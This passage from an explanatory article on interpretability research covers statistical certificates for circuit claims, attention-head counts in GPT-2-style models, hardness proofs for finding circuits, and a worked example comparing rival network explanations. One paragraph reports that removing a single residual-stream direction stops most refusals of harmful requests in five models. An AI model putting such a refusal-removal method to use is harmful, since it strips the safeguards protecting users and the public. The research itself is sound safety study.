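trials, using natural logarithms. With α = 0.05, 1/α is 20 and its logarithm is 3.0. If each trial supplies 0.01 units of evidence, the minimum is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 interventions.

If D* is zero, some mechanism for which the claim is false gives the same results, or arbitrarily close ones, in every available experiment. No number of these interventions can then establish the claim, so a different kind of experiment is needed. A certificate could be issued for the claim at most 5% of the time, which is the permitted error rate.

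A distance of 0.01 is realistic. Suppose that swapping a set of units succeeds 94% of the time and the claim is that it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim succeeds exactly 90% of the time, so

D* = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102,

and the minimum is 293 interventions. When He and colleagues tested such a claim on a small recurrent network, their certificate typically needed about 1,280, partly because it did not know in advance which set of units would work best. Halving the gap between success rate and threshold roughly quadruples the cost. At 92% the certificate needed about 5,800 interventions, and at 91% about 22,500.

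The usual practice is to estimate success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and check whether the best set passes the threshold, which tends to favour sets that were lucky on that batch. With 100 prompts, it produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts, 16% of the time. The certificates from He and colleagues made no such errors in 3,600 trials on language models.

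### Equal accuracy, different numbers of heads

He and colleagues then measured how many attention heads carry the answer when a model chooses between two names. They used interchange interventions on the heads' outputs at the last position, with pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that other researchers had trained from different random seeds:

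| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 38% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 48% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 |

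The best pair of heads succeeds 46.6% of the time in GPT-2 small and more than 90% of the time in the other models. This is a real difference, although the models also differ in their training data and in some details of their attention. The number of heads needed to reach a given success rate is a less reliable guide. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would add one head to the count for GPT-2 small and for two of the seed models. In one seed model, the number needed for 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while the best pair's success rate varied only between 93.7% and 96.3%.

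Small recurrent networks also varied. He and colleagues trained 30 of them to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were always right, but at the 90% threshold, ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

### Some set, and the set

Next, He and colleagues tried their method on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. The models had to choose between two names, recall capital cities, and answer multiple-choice questions. For each task, a search proposed small sets of heads, and a pilot study estimated how well they worked. Before the test itself, the researchers wrote down claims of the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", using seven thresholds, and the resources they expected the test to need.

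Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. Each certificate has a 5% limit on error, so if all 223 claims had been false, at most about 11 should have passed. Every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a fresh sample of prompts.

The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98%. The sets tested most often succeeded on 98.04% to 98.10% of prompts. Even at 98.10%, the theoretical minimum is about 115,000 interventions. Certificates typically required three times the minimum, which here would exceed the budget of 200,000. These claims may well be true, but the experiment was too small to establish them.

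Claims like these are relatively easy to establish because they are *existential*, meaning that one set that works is enough, regardless of how many others exist or how the researchers found it. Some of these claims covered as many as 10²⁶ possible sets.

Showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set, which can be feasible when most of them fail badly. If a pair of heads worked at least 90% of the time, it would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to dismiss it. In models with 336 heads, ruling out all 56,280 pairs took about 113,000 interventions, or roughly two each. There are 6.3 million sets of three, so ruling them all out the same way would take more than 12 million.

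He and colleagues could certify the exact number of heads where both kinds of claim succeeded. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three answer at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

Calling a set of parts "the circuit" is a much stronger claim. It implies that no other set would work, which is another universal claim and may be false, as it is for the XOR network with two working halves. It also usually implies something about what the parts compute. A certificate that three heads carry the answer at the last position doesn't show how the model found the answer or what each head contributes.

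He and colleagues expect their certificates to work for learned subspaces too. Certificates for learned subspaces would have the same weakness as alignment maps. For example, a certificate could have confirmed that the carry swaps in Llama-3.1-8B work without showing that the model itself uses carrying.

The same limits apply to a claim with more practical importance. Earlier research suggested that a model refuses harmful requests because of a single direction in its residual stream. In five models, He and colleagues certified with 120 to 200 trials that removing some direction prevents refusal of more than 90% of such requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of the 572 test requests before the direction was removed, and at most 1.4% afterward. A pragmatist could reasonably call this a success, but the certificate covers only requests drawn from the collection used in the study. A response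 also counted as a refusal only if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 12 tokens, so the certificate does not show that the models gave harmful answers.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Checking a proposed circuit is much easier than finding the smallest one. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a multilayer perceptron with ReLUs contains a circuit of at most u units that gives the same output as the whole network. This holds both for a single input and for all inputs at once. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can answer this question for every network in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

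One of their proofs converts a known hard problem into a search for a circuit. Suppose we want to know whether a group of people contains k who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues build a four-layer network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The weights are such that a working circuit of size

k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

exists exactly when the group contains k mutual acquaintances. For three people, the circuit has three units for the people, three for their acquaintances and the two extra units, which makes eight. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also be a fast method for finding groups of acquaintances.

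The search is still difficult if we look only for small circuits. A network of 1,000 units has about 8 trillion sets of five, and each unit added to the set multiplies that number. Adolfi and colleagues proved, under a similar assumption, that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general, even if the circuit's size and the network's weights are bounded. They also proved that it is hard to find a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

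These results are about the worst case, and the networks in the proofs were built to be difficult, so trained networks may be easier. The search by He and colleagues found sets of two or three heads that worked well in large models, though it had no guarantee of finding the smallest. The difficulty of finding an explanation is also a separate problem from having too many. A network could have exactly one smallest circuit that nobody can find in a reasonable time, while the tiny XOR networks had thousands of explanations that a computer could list. The proofs do undermine the realist's hope of always settling which explanation is right by searching for the simplest one.

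### From an effect to a role

Even a well-supported experimental result can be compatible with several mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, published in November 2026, Hu and colleagues argue that researchers need explicit rules for moving from one kind of conclusion to the next. A network can contain information without using it, a component can affect the output without having the role researchers give it, and knowing what each component does is not enough to know how the components work together. Hu and colleagues add that all these conclusions depend on how the researchers made their measurements.

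Research on songbirds illustrates the difference between a component mattering to a behavior and having a role in it. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the birds recover. The immediate effect reflects the shock to other regions as well as the region's own contribution. Deleting an attention head from a language model causes a similar problem, because later components compensate by different amounts on different inputs.

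Hu and colleagues recommend stating what each rival explanation predicts and then choosing an intervention for which the predictions differ. They describe a 2016 experiment by Li and others on brain activity in mice waiting to move. Activity in both hemispheres predicts the movement. This activity might depend on one hemisphere's own circuits, each hemisphere might hold a spare copy of it, or the two hemispheres might depend on each other.

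When the researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either hemisphere can therefore maintain the activity, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. This explanation combines a spare copy with mutual dependence, so it fits better than any one of the original three, and silencing only one hemisphere would not have revealed it.

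### Three rivals and two experiments

We can work through the same approach in full for a very small network. He and colleagues describe two networks that behave identically but work differently. Each has four on/off units that all update at the same time. The experimenter sets the starting states, with unit 1 as the input, and reads the output after two updates.

It helps to name the rival explanations, which here are a *recurrent network* and a *chain*. In the recurrent network, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on, though mistakes sometimes occur. Unit 2 is right 80% of the time, and unit 1 gives the output. In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1, then unit 3 copies unit 2 and gives the output. Each copy is right about 70% of the time.

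He and colleagues do not consider a third rival explanation, that unit 2 is a *dead end*. In this network, unit 4 copies unit 1, and unit 3 copies unit 4 and gives the output. Unit 2 responds to the other three units exactly as it does in the recurrent network, but it has no effect on them or on the output.

**Look for a difference.** In all three networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other starting states are. For experiments that only set the input and read this output, D* is zero, and a million trials would be no better than one. The rivals differ inside:

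| Network | What unit 2 follows after one update | Effect on the output of then flipping unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Whether an odd number of units 1, 3 and 4 were on | Matches the input 42.2% of the time |
| Chain | Unit 1 | Matches the input 42.2% of the time |
| Dead end | Whether an odd number of units 1, 3 and 4 were on | None: still matches 57.8% of the time |

Experiments that can distinguish between the explanations are worth running. If the recurrent network is the true one, recording unit 2 after the first update distinguishes it from the chain. He and colleagues calculate that with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials, averaged over all starting states.

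Choosing the starting states carefully reduces the number of trials needed. If units 1 and 3 start on and unit 4 starts off, an even number of them are on, so the recurrent network will probably turn unit 2 off, while the chain will probably turn it on. If the experiment uses only starting states like this one, where the two are likely to set unit 2 differently, the same calculation gives about nine trials.

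No number of these recordings would rule out the dead end, because its unit 2 behaves the same way. Ruling it out requires an intervention, such as flipping unit 2 between the two updates, which changes the output in the recurrent network but not in the dead end. The change is small, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 with the same sensor takes about 97 trials.

Only the recurrent network remains of the three explanations, but there could be others that nobody has listed. We can still conclude that, if the network has only four units, any explanation that fits both experiments must include a loop. Unit 2 receives information from units 1, 3 and 4, and the output unit receives information from unit 2. Since the output unit must be one of the four, information can travel from it to unit 2 and back.

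If the network might have hidden units, that conclusion no longer follows. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a counterpart without loops that gives the same outputs after any chosen number of updates. For four units and two updates, the counterpart has 12 units in three layers of four. The middle layer's version of unit 2 would pass both experiments. An investigator who cannot rule out this counterpart should report that unit 2 combines information from the other three and that the output depends on it. The report should leave open whether the network has a loop and what units 3 and 4 compute.
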